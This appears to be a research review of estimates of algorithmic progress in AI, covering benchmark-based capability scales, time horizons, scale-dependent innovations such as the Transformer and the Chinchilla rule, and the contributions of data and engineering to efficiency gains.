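Few benchmarks, or standard tests, last a decade, because models soon get nearly everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by combining 38 benchmarks into a single scale. It gives each model a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty score, chosen so that a model gets about half the marks on a benchmark when the two scores are equal. Researchers can then compare models that never took the same test. On this scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65.

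To estimate software progress, they assumed that

capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *q*

where *k* is the benefit of extra compute and *q* is the quality of a model's algorithms and data. The estimate takes three steps:

1. Find *k* from families of models that share the same training recipe but differ in size, so that *q* is constant within each family.
2. Use this *k* to work out *q* for each leading model, and measure how much *q* rises in a year.
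3. Convert the rise into compute. The compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(rise in *q* / *k*) a year.

On average *k* was 0.168 and *q* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6. But only three families had enough data, all from Meta's Llama series, and their results differed.

| Family used to estimate *k* | *k* | Fall in compute needed per year | 95% interval |
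|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5× | 2–10× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 1–10× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 7–50× |

A low *k* increases the estimate because less of the improvement is attributed to compute, which makes *q* appear to rise faster, and because each unit of *q* is equivalent to more compute. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

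Among the other approaches tried, estimating *k* from all models at once gave 2.7-fold a year, but this attributes some of the benefit of better software to compute, since newer models tend to have both more compute and better software. An ordinary regression on compute and date gave 20-fold. Holding capability fixed gave rates from 2-fold to 400-fold across ten overlapping capability ranges, with a median of about 10-fold. The range from 0.9 to 1.2 on the capability scale gave 3-fold, and the range from 1.2 to 1.5 gave 400-fold.

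Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used a different measure of capability. A model's *time horizon* is the length of the software tasks, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In Whitfill and colleagues' model,

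growth of horizon = *s* × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

where *s* is the number of times the horizon doubles when compute doubles once and the methods stay the same. They examined this relation in two families, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and found it fairly constant over about four orders of magnitude of compute. If we know *s* and the growth of the horizon and of compute, what remains is algorithmic progress.

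Suppose the horizon and training compute both double every seven months, or about 1.7 times a year. If *s* is 0.5, effective compute must double 3.4 times a year. Training compute supplies half of those doublings, so algorithms must supply the other 1.7, which is a 3.3-fold gain each year. The same calculation gives 5.9-fold if *s* is 0.4 and 2.2-fold if *s* is 0.6. Whitfill and colleagues estimated about 3.5-fold. They acknowledged that their evidence on the relation came from only two families and that the gains seemed to level off at the top.

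Aaron Scher's 2025 estimate, which Ho describes in Epoch AI's newsletter, holds the level of performance fixed. The median of Scher's fits was 16-fold a year. Scher's overall guess was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

Ho's own guess in 2026 was 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. It is higher than most of the central estimates partly because it is meant to cover all training, including post-training. Ho admitted that his number might change from one day to the next. He also cites OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. Based on how MMLU scores rose with compute in other GPT models, this improvement corresponds to a lower rate of 2-fold to 5-fold a year.

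| Estimate | Evidence | Fall in compute needed per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | Not given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | ImageNet networks | 2.5× | 1.4–10× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× (95%) |
| Scher | Models at fixed capability | 20× | 2–200× (80%) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizons, 2019–2025 | 3.5× | 2–40× (95%) |
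| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Combined benchmarks | 6× | 1–50× (across families) |
| Anson Ho, 2026 | Judgment, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |

The intervals are not fully comparable, because some cover only statistical error and others include the researcher's doubts about the method. When Ho recalculated the 2024 interval with updated data, it widened to a range of 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

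### Two models a month apart

OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4. The two performed similarly, but GPT-5 used roughly five times less training compute. If we treat the pair as a trend, the compute needed fell 5-fold in a month, which over a year is

5¹² ≈ 244,000,000

At that rate, a training run that cost a billion dollars would cost about four dollars a year later. Ho, Denain and colleagues give this example as a warning about their own fixed-capability estimates.

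The calculation treats a difference between two companies as a month of progress. OpenAI probably had more efficient methods than xAI throughout that month, and perhaps long before. If GPT-5 had come out a month before Grok 4, the same figures would have implied that software was rapidly getting worse.

Short intervals also magnify every other kind of error. If we overstate the fall in compute by a factor of two, the yearly rate comes out 1.19 times too high for models four years apart, and 4,096 times too high for models a month apart. A trend line through several models is safer than a single pair, but some lines in this literature have only three or four points.

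### Why the estimates disagree

Developers often do not disclose how much compute they used to train a model, so outsiders either estimate it or leave the model out, which excludes many of the models that matter most. This is also why the Rosetta Stone paper estimates *k* entirely from Llama models, since Meta published several sizes of each along with their training details. Few models remain at each capability level once researchers also require similar capability and a later release date. When a model learned from the outputs of a larger one, the usual compute figure omits the compute used to train the larger model, which makes the smaller one look more efficient than it was.

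Most of the fitted equations also assume that all laboratories are equally skilled at any given date. Ho reports an argument by Parker Whitfill that this could make the estimates much too fast or much too slow. For one of Ho's own papers, the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than estimated. A correction of that size would reduce an estimate of 3-fold a year to about 1.13-fold.

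The error can go in either direction. Suppose training compute grows 4-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold, and each doubling of effective compute improves performance by the same amount. Suppose also that in any given year, one laboratory has ten times as much compute as another and its methods are three times as efficient, so it has 30 times the effective compute. If an equation that omits the difference in efficiency is fitted to such comparisons, it attributes the whole advantage to the tenfold difference in compute. It therefore overestimates the effect of compute, attributes too little of each year's improvement to algorithms, and puts algorithmic progress at about 1.3-fold a year instead of the true 3-fold. If the more efficient laboratory instead has a tenth of the other's compute, the equation underestimates the effect of compute and puts algorithmic progress at about 29-fold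 a year.

Estimating the value of compute within a single family of models avoids this problem, which is a good reason to prefer the Rosetta Stone paper's main result to its simple regression. Some differences between laboratories remain, however, because the leading models whose quality the researchers track over time come from several companies.

Developers may also train models to do well on particular benchmarks without making them equally good at other work. Ho, Denain and colleagues tested for this by comparing benchmarks on which a major laboratory had reported a score with benchmarks on which none had. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the first group, or about two months of progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. The test was fairly weak because it compared only nine benchmarks with ten, and because reporting a score on a benchmark is not the same as training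 for that benchmark.

Such an advantage affects the measured *rate* only if it grows over time. If all 0.12 units had appeared in a single year, removing them would cut that year's estimate from 6-fold to about 3-fold. Ho thinks benchmark targeting should make us only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, because models do generalise to some extent.

The largest gap in the data concerns post-training, where developers have made many of their recent improvements, including training models to reason at length before answering. Too little information about post-training compute is public to estimate a trend. Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper leaves post-training out. The newer estimates include some of its benefits because they use the scores of finished models, but they mostly omit the compute it required. If a company uses ten times as much compute for post-training and outsiders do not count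 it, the resulting improvement looks like software progress.

The existing figures for post-training are rough. Anthropic has informally estimated a 3-fold gain a year, without explaining the estimate. Ho and Berg (2025) found that early reasoning models brought a gain equivalent to using about 10 times as much compute on some science and mathematics tests. Davidson and colleagues (2023) found that a single post-training technique was usually equivalent to using 5 to 30 times as much compute. These last two figures describe one-time gains, so we can't convert them to a yearly rate without knowing how often researchers make such discoveries.

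### What the estimates support together

The evidence supports the claim that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls several-fold a year, but it doesn't establish an exact rate. Studies using fixed levels of performance, fitted scaling laws, combined benchmarks and time horizons all give central estimates above 1.5-fold a year, and most fall between 2.5-fold and 20-fold. Hernandez and Brown made the cleanest measurement, because they could count operations directly instead of guessing how much compute a company had used. Their estimate is also the slowest, but it covers image recognition at an easy level and excludes the gains that first made that level possible.

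The estimates are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Anson Ho contributed to three of the seven in the table, and several rely on Epoch AI's data. The fitted equations also share the assumption of exponential progress at a constant rate. Even so, only the slowest progress consistent with Whitfill's argument would be close to stagnation, and that argument could equally mean that progress is faster than the estimates suggest.

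The range of Ho's estimate matters more than its central figure for dividing progress between software and compute. If training compute grows 4-fold a year, software progress of 2-fold a year would account for 33% of the growth in effective compute, in log terms, and software progress of 50-fold a year would account for 74%. Software could therefore have contributed anywhere from half as much as compute to nearly three times as much within Ho's interval.

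We also cannot tell whether software progress has sped up. Estimates from before 2025 range from 1.7-fold to 2.7-fold. Later estimates are mostly higher, but they also use different tests and include some post-training. Whitfill and colleagues' result, which covers 2019 to 2025, is close to the older figures.

Compounding a yearly rate over a long period is also risky. Ho and colleagues calculated that their rate implied a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, but no comparison in their data showed a gain of even 10,000-fold. They did not think their results showed that modern methods would let a very small model match a much larger one. Their main equation gives an innovation the same value at every scale of compute, but small-scale experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and others, 2025) found a total gain of only 7.9-fold over an older design.

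## The view that algorithmic gains depend on growing compute

A 7.9-fold gain is far smaller than the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues' rate implies. Both figures could be right if some methods are *scale-dependent innovations*, which reduce compute by a larger factor in larger training runs. Such a method might reduce compute by a factor of eight in a small experiment and by a factor of thousands in a run that costs millions of dollars.

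On this view, a few scale-dependent innovations can look like a stream of inventions when budgets grow steadily. Suppose researchers invent only one new method, and its saving over the old method grows in proportion to *C*⁰·⁴, where *C* is training compute. If the largest training runs grow 4-fold a year, the saving grows by a factor of 4⁰·⁴, or about 1.7, every year. After ten years it has grown 256-fold. Anyone who compared each year's best model with the old method would see rapid exponential progress in algorithms, but that progress would end as soon as budgets stopped growing. In the worked example of effective compute, where algorithms improve 3-fold a year, a single old invention could supply about half of that improvement in log terms.

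Ho and colleagues could not have detected this with their main equation. Leading models used more compute each year, so gains that came from scale would appear in the equation as gains from the passage of time.

### Removing innovations one at a time

Hans Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, tested the idea in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, first released in November 2025 and later revised. They began with *ablations*, experiments in which a researcher replaces one component of a working system and measures how much worse the system does.

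Their system was a Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters. They put older components back into it, tried several learning rates for each version, and recorded how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that all versions achieved.

| Newer component | What it does | Saving in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising before each step instead of after | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | 1.87× |
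| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | Adapts the size of the adjustment to each weight | 1.67× |
| Rotary position encoding | Represents how far apart two words are | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU | Changes the function that each layer applies | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm | Simplifies the normalising | 1.09× |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Change how fast the adjustments shrink | Under 1.05× |

The savings were also smaller in combination. When the researchers reversed four of the changes at once, efficiency fell 1.33-fold, rather than the 3.55-fold predicted by multiplying the separate savings. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would probably do worse than it did in the Model T because the rest of the car was designed for a different engine. Reversing one change at a time therefore overstates what each change contributed.

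The size of this discount is uncertain. The 1.33 figure comes from curves fitted to models of several sizes, but individual training runs give 2.7. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the papers introducing these innovations reported larger savings than later papers that tested them.

Some innovations were too hard to test in a small model, so the researchers took estimates from other papers. They allowed a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, about 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. In the first version of the paper, these estimates brought the total at small scale to about 60-fold. Ho and colleagues' figure is more than 350 times larger.

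### The Transformer against the LSTM

The researchers then looked for innovations whose value changes with scale. Their most important comparison was between the Transformer and the LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design for language models before 2017.

An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and carries a fixed-size memory from each token to the next. Adjustable gates control what the memory keeps and forgets. Information about a word 100 tokens back has to survive 100 updates of the memory. A Transformer compares each token directly with earlier ones, and in training it can process all the tokens of a passage at once. But the number of comparisons grows with the square of the passage's length. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, argue that this overhead is impractical at low levels of compute but worthwhile in larger models.

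Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at eight widths on a sample of web text. The Transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had 1.6 million to 11.2 million. The researchers tuned the learning rate at four or more sizes of each design and used the trend to set it at the others. They subtracted 1.9, an estimate of the loss that no model could avoid, from each loss and fitted a curve to the best results from 10¹⁶ FLOP upward.

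The Transformer's loss fell faster with compute than the LSTM's. In the first version of the paper, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3 and 26 times as much to reach 4.4. But the curves for the modern Transformer and for one with the four older components were nearly parallel, so replacing those components saved about the same proportion of compute at every size tested. The choice between Adam and plain gradient descent also made little difference to the slope.

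A small difference in slope is enough to produce a growing gap. Suppose the avoidable part of the loss falls in proportion to *C*⁻ᵃ for the Transformer and *C*⁻ᵇ for the LSTM. To match a Transformer trained with compute *C*, an LSTM needs compute in proportion to *C* raised to the power *a*/*b*. The Transformer's saving therefore grows as

saving ∝ *C*ᵞ, where *γ* = *a*/*b* − 1

If the two slopes are equal, *γ* is zero and the saving is the same at every scale.

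### The Chinchilla balance

The other scale-dependent change was in how developers divide a training compute budget between parameters and tokens of data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to use most of any increase in compute to add parameters. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, and they demonstrated this with a model called Chinchilla. Given 100 times as much compute, a developer who follows the Chinchilla rule makes the model 10 times as large and trains it on 10 times as much data. Under Kaplan's rule, the model would be about 30 times as large and trained on a little more than 3 times as much data.

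Later researchers traced Kaplan's error to the small size of the models tested, an incomplete parameter count, and a warm-up period of the same length in every run. The two rules perform similarly within the range that Kaplan tested but diverge in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues calculated from Hoffmann's scaling law that the typical leading model of 2023 would need 3.7 times as much compute under Kaplan's rule, and that of 2025 nearly 10 times as much. They did not train models under both rules to compare them.

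The change to the Chinchilla balance was an unusual kind of algorithmic progress, because part of it was a one-time gain from correcting a mistake that had led developers to waste compute since 2020.

### Extending the curve

The gap between the LSTM and the Transformer gives an estimate of *γ*. A loss of 5.3 corresponds to a Transformer trained with about 10¹⁵ FLOP. On the fitted curve, it takes about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP to reach 4.4. So

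*γ* = ln(26 / 6.3) / ln(3 × 10¹⁶ / 10¹⁵) = 1.42 / 3.40 ≈ 0.42

At 10²³ FLOP, which is 10⁸ times as much compute as at the first point, the saving would be

6.3 × (10⁸)⁰·⁴² ≈ 14,000

The first version of the paper gives a total of 21,400 at 2 × 10²³ FLOP, its estimate for the leading models of 2025. Without the factor of 2 for mixture of experts, the comparable figure is 10,700. A line through two points gives about 18,000 at the same compute, which is fairly close for such a crude method.

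The result depends heavily on the exponent, however.

| Exponent *γ* | Saving at 10²³ FLOP |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1,600× |
| 0.35 | 4,000× |
| 0.42 | 14,000× |
| 0.50 | 63,000× |

The measurements do not determine the exponent to within a range this narrow. In the revised paper, the two gaps are 7.9 and 29 instead of 6.3 and 26. With the same amounts of compute, the exponent falls to 0.38 and the saving at 10²³ FLOP falls to about 9,000. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a commentary from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, gives the gaps as about 6 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 28 at 10¹⁷. Those figures imply an exponent of 0.33 and a saving of less than 3,000.

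The slopes of the original curves show why. The Transformer's slope in the paper is 0.094, so an exponent of 0.42 implies a slope of about 0.066 for the LSTM. If better tuning had raised the LSTM's slope to 0.070, the compute saving at 10²³ FLOP would have been a factor of about 3,500, a quarter of the original estimate.

The paper's totals for the years up to 2023 changed in the same way. It assumes that 1.3 × 10²² FLOP was typical of leading models in 2023.

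| | First version | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Total gain over an LSTM | 6,930× | 3,360× |
| Share from the Transformer and Chinchilla, in log terms | 89% | 88% |

The revision halves the total but hardly changes the share that comes from the Transformer and the Chinchilla balance. In log terms, these two changes account for most of the gain at any plausible exponent, because the other innovations on the list amount to only about 2.7-fold. Even with an exponent of 0.30, the two changes would account for about 87%. We can therefore be more confident that they mattered most, among the innovations the researchers considered, than we can be in any estimate of how much compute they saved.

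### How progress depends on the reference model

If the value of a method depends on scale, the rate of algorithmic progress depends on which older method we compare it with. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by 63% a year, but they are always twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so the second comparison shows no progress. Measured gains over the LSTM could therefore stay large every year even if the methods available to developers did not change.

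Forethought calculates from the paper's first version that efficiency grew 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 at the rising compute levels of leading models, but only 155-fold at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. The doubling time is about 7 months in the first case and 13 in the second. Most of the 155-fold gain comes from the Transformer. Over eight years, the 2.7-fold gain from the scale-independent innovations would mean a doubling only every five or six years.

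In their summary of the same research, Cunningham and colleagues put algorithmic progress at 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the frontier. On these figures, a company with a small budget has benefited much less from new algorithms than one with a large budget.

### Sorting innovations by their dependence on compute

Sanderson and colleagues, at the University of Chicago, had already argued that the biggest innovations need large amounts of compute. They called an innovation *compute-independent* if it brought similar gains at low and high levels of compute, and *compute-dependent* if it helped little or did harm at low levels but helped a lot at high ones. They used published results to estimate how much compute the innovations saved, then tested some of them in two small language models.

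| Innovation | Class | Published results | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20–50× | | |
| Mixture of experts | Dependent | 7–11× | | |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 4.8–7× | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 1× | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.7× | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.67× | 1.84× | 1.42× |
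| FlashAttention | Independent | 1× | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| Last three together | Independent | | 3.48× | 1.80× |

Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. Multi-query attention reduces the memory a trained model needs, so most of its benefit comes when people use the model and does not appear in the table.

The estimate for the Transformer comes from machine translation. The smaller of the two original Transformers did at least as well as a competing model trained with 23 times as much compute, and the larger one matched a group of networks trained with 52 times as much. The upper estimate for mixture of experts is weaker because it compares DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, with Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.8 million, and the two models differ in many ways besides mixture of experts.

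On a log scale, compute-dependent innovations account for about 88% of the total gain, using the middle values of the published estimates. The revised *On the Origin* paper has the same share, but this is a coincidence, because the two lists of innovations differ. The Transformer contributes the most in both. In the newsletter article *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025), a member of the Chicago team, puts the compute-dependent share at perhaps 99%, which seems too high on a log scale.

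The experiments are less convincing than the survey of published results. Both models trained for only 50,000 of the roughly 600,000 steps that full training would take, and one was only about twice the size of the other. The two compute-dependent methods did less harm in the larger model, as the team expected, but neither improved it. The published results also contain an error somewhere. In the larger model, both methods finished with a lower loss than the unmodified network, so their savings should be at least 1 by the team's own definition.

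The compute-independent innovations also departed from expectation, with their combined saving falling from 3.48-fold to 1.80-fold as the model roughly doubled in size, a loss of about half in log terms. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but these results do not fit the label "compute-independent" well.

The savings from the three innovations combined almost fully. Multiplying the separate savings in the smaller model gives a factor of 3.65, close to the measured 3.48, whereas the four changes in the MIT experiments together saved far less than the product of their separate savings. The Model T problem applies mainly to the work of Gundlach's team, which put old parts into a new design, whereas Sanderson's team added new parts to an old design.

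### Problems with the extrapolation

The largest Transformer in the MIT experiments used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the usual formula, so the estimate for 2023 extrapolates the curves by almost five orders of magnitude. Nobody has trained an LSTM at that scale, and a developer would have little reason to pay for one.

The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage. It had a single layer, which earlier research suggested was best for networks of about 10 million parameters, but nobody knows the best design for one a thousand times larger. Turning off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, reduced one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that undiscovered settings could narrow the gap or change its slope. They found very little research on scaling LSTMs, whereas Transformers have benefited from years of tuning. They also left out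 improved LSTMs developed after 2018.

Independent evidence supports some difference in slope. The paper cites Droppo and Elibol's 2021 tests on speech models, in which the Transformer also improved faster with scale than the LSTM. Other studies it cites, including one that compared Transformers with partly LSTM-based translation systems, found little difference in slope between designs.

The paper may also understate how much progress depended on scale. It treats mixture of experts as a constant 2-fold saving, but Forethought points to two studies in which the saving grows with compute, reaching 7-fold at 10²² FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. Using the 7-fold figure in the revised total and counting mixture of experts as scale-dependent would raise the scale-dependent share from 88% to about 97%.

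### Progress at a fixed level of performance

A more serious objection comes from progress at fixed levels of performance. If an invention's value grows only with compute, the compute it saves at a given level of performance stays the same from year to year. GPT-2 was already a Transformer in 2019, so the switch from LSTMs cannot explain any later fall in the compute needed to match it.

Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless report that the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Ho and colleagues estimate an even faster fall for GPT-2, a halving every 5.9 months. Correcting Kaplan's error might explain a few-fold reduction, and the other innovations in the MIT paper a further 2.7-fold, which leaves most of the fall unexplained.

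Cunningham and colleagues attribute the 700-fold fall to algorithmic progress, but training time also depends on engineering and chip speed, so the reduction in operations may be less than 700-fold. Better data could also explain some of the fall. Even after a generous allowance for these factors, the figure is hard to reconcile with the claim that efficiency at modest scales has barely improved since the Transformer.

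### Data and post-training

The 88% share covers only the innovations on the researchers' list. If we include their rough factors of 3 for datasets and 1.6 for tokenisation in the revised total, and assume that neither depends on scale, the share of the two big changes falls to about 74%. The list also leaves out post-training.

Forethought suspects that post-training for reasoning models also depends on scale. This training rewards correct answers, so a model that almost never answers correctly has little to learn from, and small models stop improving sooner than large ones. But nobody has measured how the value of this training changes with compute. A clean experiment would be difficult, because the training comes after several other stages and its main benefit is probably on kinds of task the model did not practise.

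### Whether research followed scale

The historical record doesn't directly show what researchers would have found if computing power had stopped growing. Developers with growing budgets had strong reasons to look for methods that worked best in the largest runs and to drop methods that helped only small models. With fixed budgets, they might have put their effort into small-scale efficiency and made more progress on it. If so, progress at small scale was slow partly because researchers were focused on large runs.

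Data filtering may be an example. Forethought cites a study in which removing low-quality text helped models trained with little compute but became harmful as compute increased. A developer that expected its next model to be much larger would have little use for the method, while one with a permanently small compute budget would want it.

Growing compute may also have made the big innovations easier to find. At 10¹⁵ FLOP, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM is small enough for a badly chosen learning rate to hide much of it. Forethought argues that with 2026 compute budgets, even a terrible version of the Transformer would beat the LSTM by a factor of 100 instead of 1,000, so the advantage would be obvious. This resembles Hanson's explanation that researchers have plenty of ideas and need computers to find out which ones work, except that here larger runs help even if researchers don't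 run more of them.

According to Josephson, Tom Davidson replies that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few training runs are at the frontier. Josephson answers that what counts as "small" has changed. An experiment on hundreds of advanced chips is small compared with the training of GPT-4, but almost no one could have afforded it a few years earlier, and it may be large enough to reveal a compute-dependent method.

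Kaplan's error partly supports Josephson, since it came from extrapolating from models that were too small. However, Hoffmann and colleagues corrected his rule only about two years later by studying how performance changed over a range of model sizes, which is the kind of extrapolation Davidson has in mind.

### Inferences for takeoff

Gundlach and colleagues infer that limits on computing power, whether from energy, chip supply or regulation, could also substantially slow algorithmic progress. Josephson concludes that this makes a software-only takeoff harder, because automated researchers would need large amounts of compute to find and test the most valuable methods. Sanderson and colleagues still expect some progress with a fixed stock of chips, since researchers can test compute-independent improvements with little compute and could probably automate the search for them.

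Critics can accept that past gains depended on scale and still expect a fast takeoff. If compute stopped growing today, the largest training runs would stay near 10²⁶ FLOP, not 10¹⁸, so a new method could deliver its full large-scale advantage as soon as someone found it. Forethought therefore thinks that scale dependence could make a software intelligence explosion either less or more likely, because it lowers the estimate of past progress at constant compute but also makes the past less useful for predicting what researchers might find at unexplored scales.

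## How much comes from data and engineering

The cost of matching GPT-2 has fallen much further than scale-dependent methods can explain, and better data and better engineering are the most likely reasons for the rest of the drop. On a fixed stock of chips, engineering gains eventually reach limits, but nobody knows how much progress could come from better data.

### Byrnes's five categories

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes sorted the improvements in language models into five categories. Byrnes wrote that he was "not remotely an expert" on the topic and had never trained a language model, so his figures are guesses. He revised several of them after readers objected.

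| Category | Examples | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning methods | Network designs, optimisers | A large gain from the Transformer, then less than 10× since 2018 |
| Long-context methods | Ways to store less about earlier text | Very important, but no figure |
| Optimisations for particular machines | Faster kernels, lower precision | Perhaps 20× over a crude first version, or 3× over one some months old |
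| Data | Expert-written, filtered and synthetic text | Important, but no general figure |
| Changes that are not about efficiency | Training on human feedback, reasoning, images, tools | Not applicable |

Byrnes reached his estimate for core methods by multiplying three smaller guesses. He allowed a factor of up to 3 for mixture of experts, less than 1.5 for a handful of small changes that Gundlach and colleagues had examined, and 2 for methods they had left out. The product is about 9, or 1.3-fold a year over eight years. He had first put the total at 3 to 5, but raised it after a reader listed more than a dozen newer methods from the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2. The reader credited one of them, the Muon optimiser, with a 2-fold saving, which alone would equal Byrnes's whole allowance for omitted methods.

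Long-context methods let a model work with long documents. A Transformer stores data about every earlier token, so with a long text the chip runs short of memory and spends most of its time waiting for data. Multi-query attention, from 2019, shrank this store but made the model somewhat worse, and later designs recovered most of the lost quality. YaRN adapts a model trained mostly on short texts to long ones with little extra training. These gains are hard to express as compute savings because older models could not practically do the same task.

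The last category is more disputable. One reader argued that reasoning and training on human feedback do count as efficiency gains, because a small model that has them can match a much larger one that doesn't. Ho and Berg used this kind of comparison to get their tenfold figure for reasoning models. Byrnes replied that he was only asking whether these changes explained the published rates of progress, not belittling them.

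### Engineering and its ceilings

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a chip. FlashAttention, a faster kernel for the attention step, made some training runs about three times as fast and sped up others by less. The gain depends on how much of a run's time is spent on attention. If attention takes 30% of the time, making it three times as fast speeds up the whole run by a factor of 1.25. Even an instantaneous attention step would give only 1.43, by the same arithmetic that Brooks applied to programmers.

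Lower precision means storing each number in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the data a chip has to move, and recent chips also perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. Rounding makes each training step slightly less accurate, so the model may need more steps. There is little room for further reductions, since 8 bits can be halved only three more times before one bit is left. Older chips without fast 8-bit circuits gain little, so part of this improvement should be credited to hardware.

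Utilization is the share of a chip's rated speed that a training run achieves. A reader of Byrnes's post collected published figures:

| Training run | Chips | Utilization |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM, 2019 | 1 | 30% |
| PaLM, 2022 | 6,000 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1, 2024 | 16,000 | 38–43% |
| MegaScale, 2024 | 12,000 | 55% |
| Llama 4, 2025 | 32,000 | 39% |

The utilization figures vary by less than a factor of two over six years, even though the clusters became thousands of times larger and the chips much faster. Utilization can't exceed 100%, so a company at 40% could gain at most a factor of 2.5. Cunningham and colleagues likewise point out that a kernel running at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as fast.

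Engineers can keep finding improvements as long as new chips and larger clusters keep creating new problems to solve. On fixed hardware, the possible gains are much smaller. Perfect utilization would bring a one-time 2.5-fold gain, which is less than one year of algorithmic progress in the worked example of effective compute, where algorithms improve 3-fold a year.

### Counting the same gain twice

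Byrnes gives an example in which a company trains at 60% utilization, buys more chips, and falls to 40% because the chips now spend more time waiting for one another. Its engineers then get utilization back to 60%. Suppose the company went from 1,000 chips to 2,000:

| Stage | Chips | Utilization | Equivalent number of fully used chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original cluster | 1,000 | 60% | 600 |
| Larger cluster | 2,000 | 40% | 800 |
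| After engineering | 2,000 | 60% | 1,200 |

Useful computing power doubled. We can credit the whole doubling to the purchase of chips, or credit a factor of 1.33 to the purchase and 1.5 to the engineers. But multiplying the full factor of 2 from the chip count by the engineers' 1.5 counts the engineers' contribution twice and gives a threefold gain instead of the actual doubling.

The same mistake can occur when a company buys chips that support lower precision. Its engineers may work hard to make training succeed at that precision, cutting the cost by, say, a factor of 1.3. If the estimate of hardware progress uses the new chips' higher rated speed, it already includes this saving, and counting it again as algorithmic progress would overstate growth in effective compute.

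### Millidge's case for data

Beren Millidge (2025), an AI researcher, argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is progress in data. His main example compares two openly released models, Llama 2 (2023) and Qwen3 (2025). They have almost the same design and training set-up, but Qwen3 performs far better. Its developers used more data, and the data was much closer to the tasks that models are tested on. Millidge thinks that matching Qwen3 with Llama 2's kind of data would take many orders of magnitude more compute, even if the supply of that data were unlimited.

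He compares this to the Flynn effect, the rise in IQ scores from one generation to the next. Developers used to train models on web pages with little filtering. They now add large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Llama 2 may still answer questions about obscure forum posts from 2008 better than Qwen3, but nobody tests for that. The measured gain therefore depends on which skills people test.

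Millidge also points to spending on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI developers as far as he could tell. This money pays doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and worked answers, and funds practice environments such as replicas of popular websites. The spending shows that developers value data highly, but it doesn't measure how much compute the data saves. Millidge admits that he offers no detailed evidence and relies mainly on his experience in the field.

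Anson Ho, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, finds the argument plausible. He notes that DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so his guess of 10-fold progress a year would imply a million-fold gain in efficiency between them. Their designs don't seem different enough to explain a gain that large. Capabilities also improved in the year before he wrote, even though training compute didn't grow much. Better data can explain that more easily than scale-dependent methods can. But he isn't sure the argument fits the numbers, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress.

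Millidge's argument also applies more to some measures of performance than to others. Byrnes argues that better training data helps only slightly with predicting a fixed collection of text, the measure behind Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate, but can help a great deal with exam questions. Data is therefore a better explanation for the high benchmark-based estimates than for the 2024 estimate.

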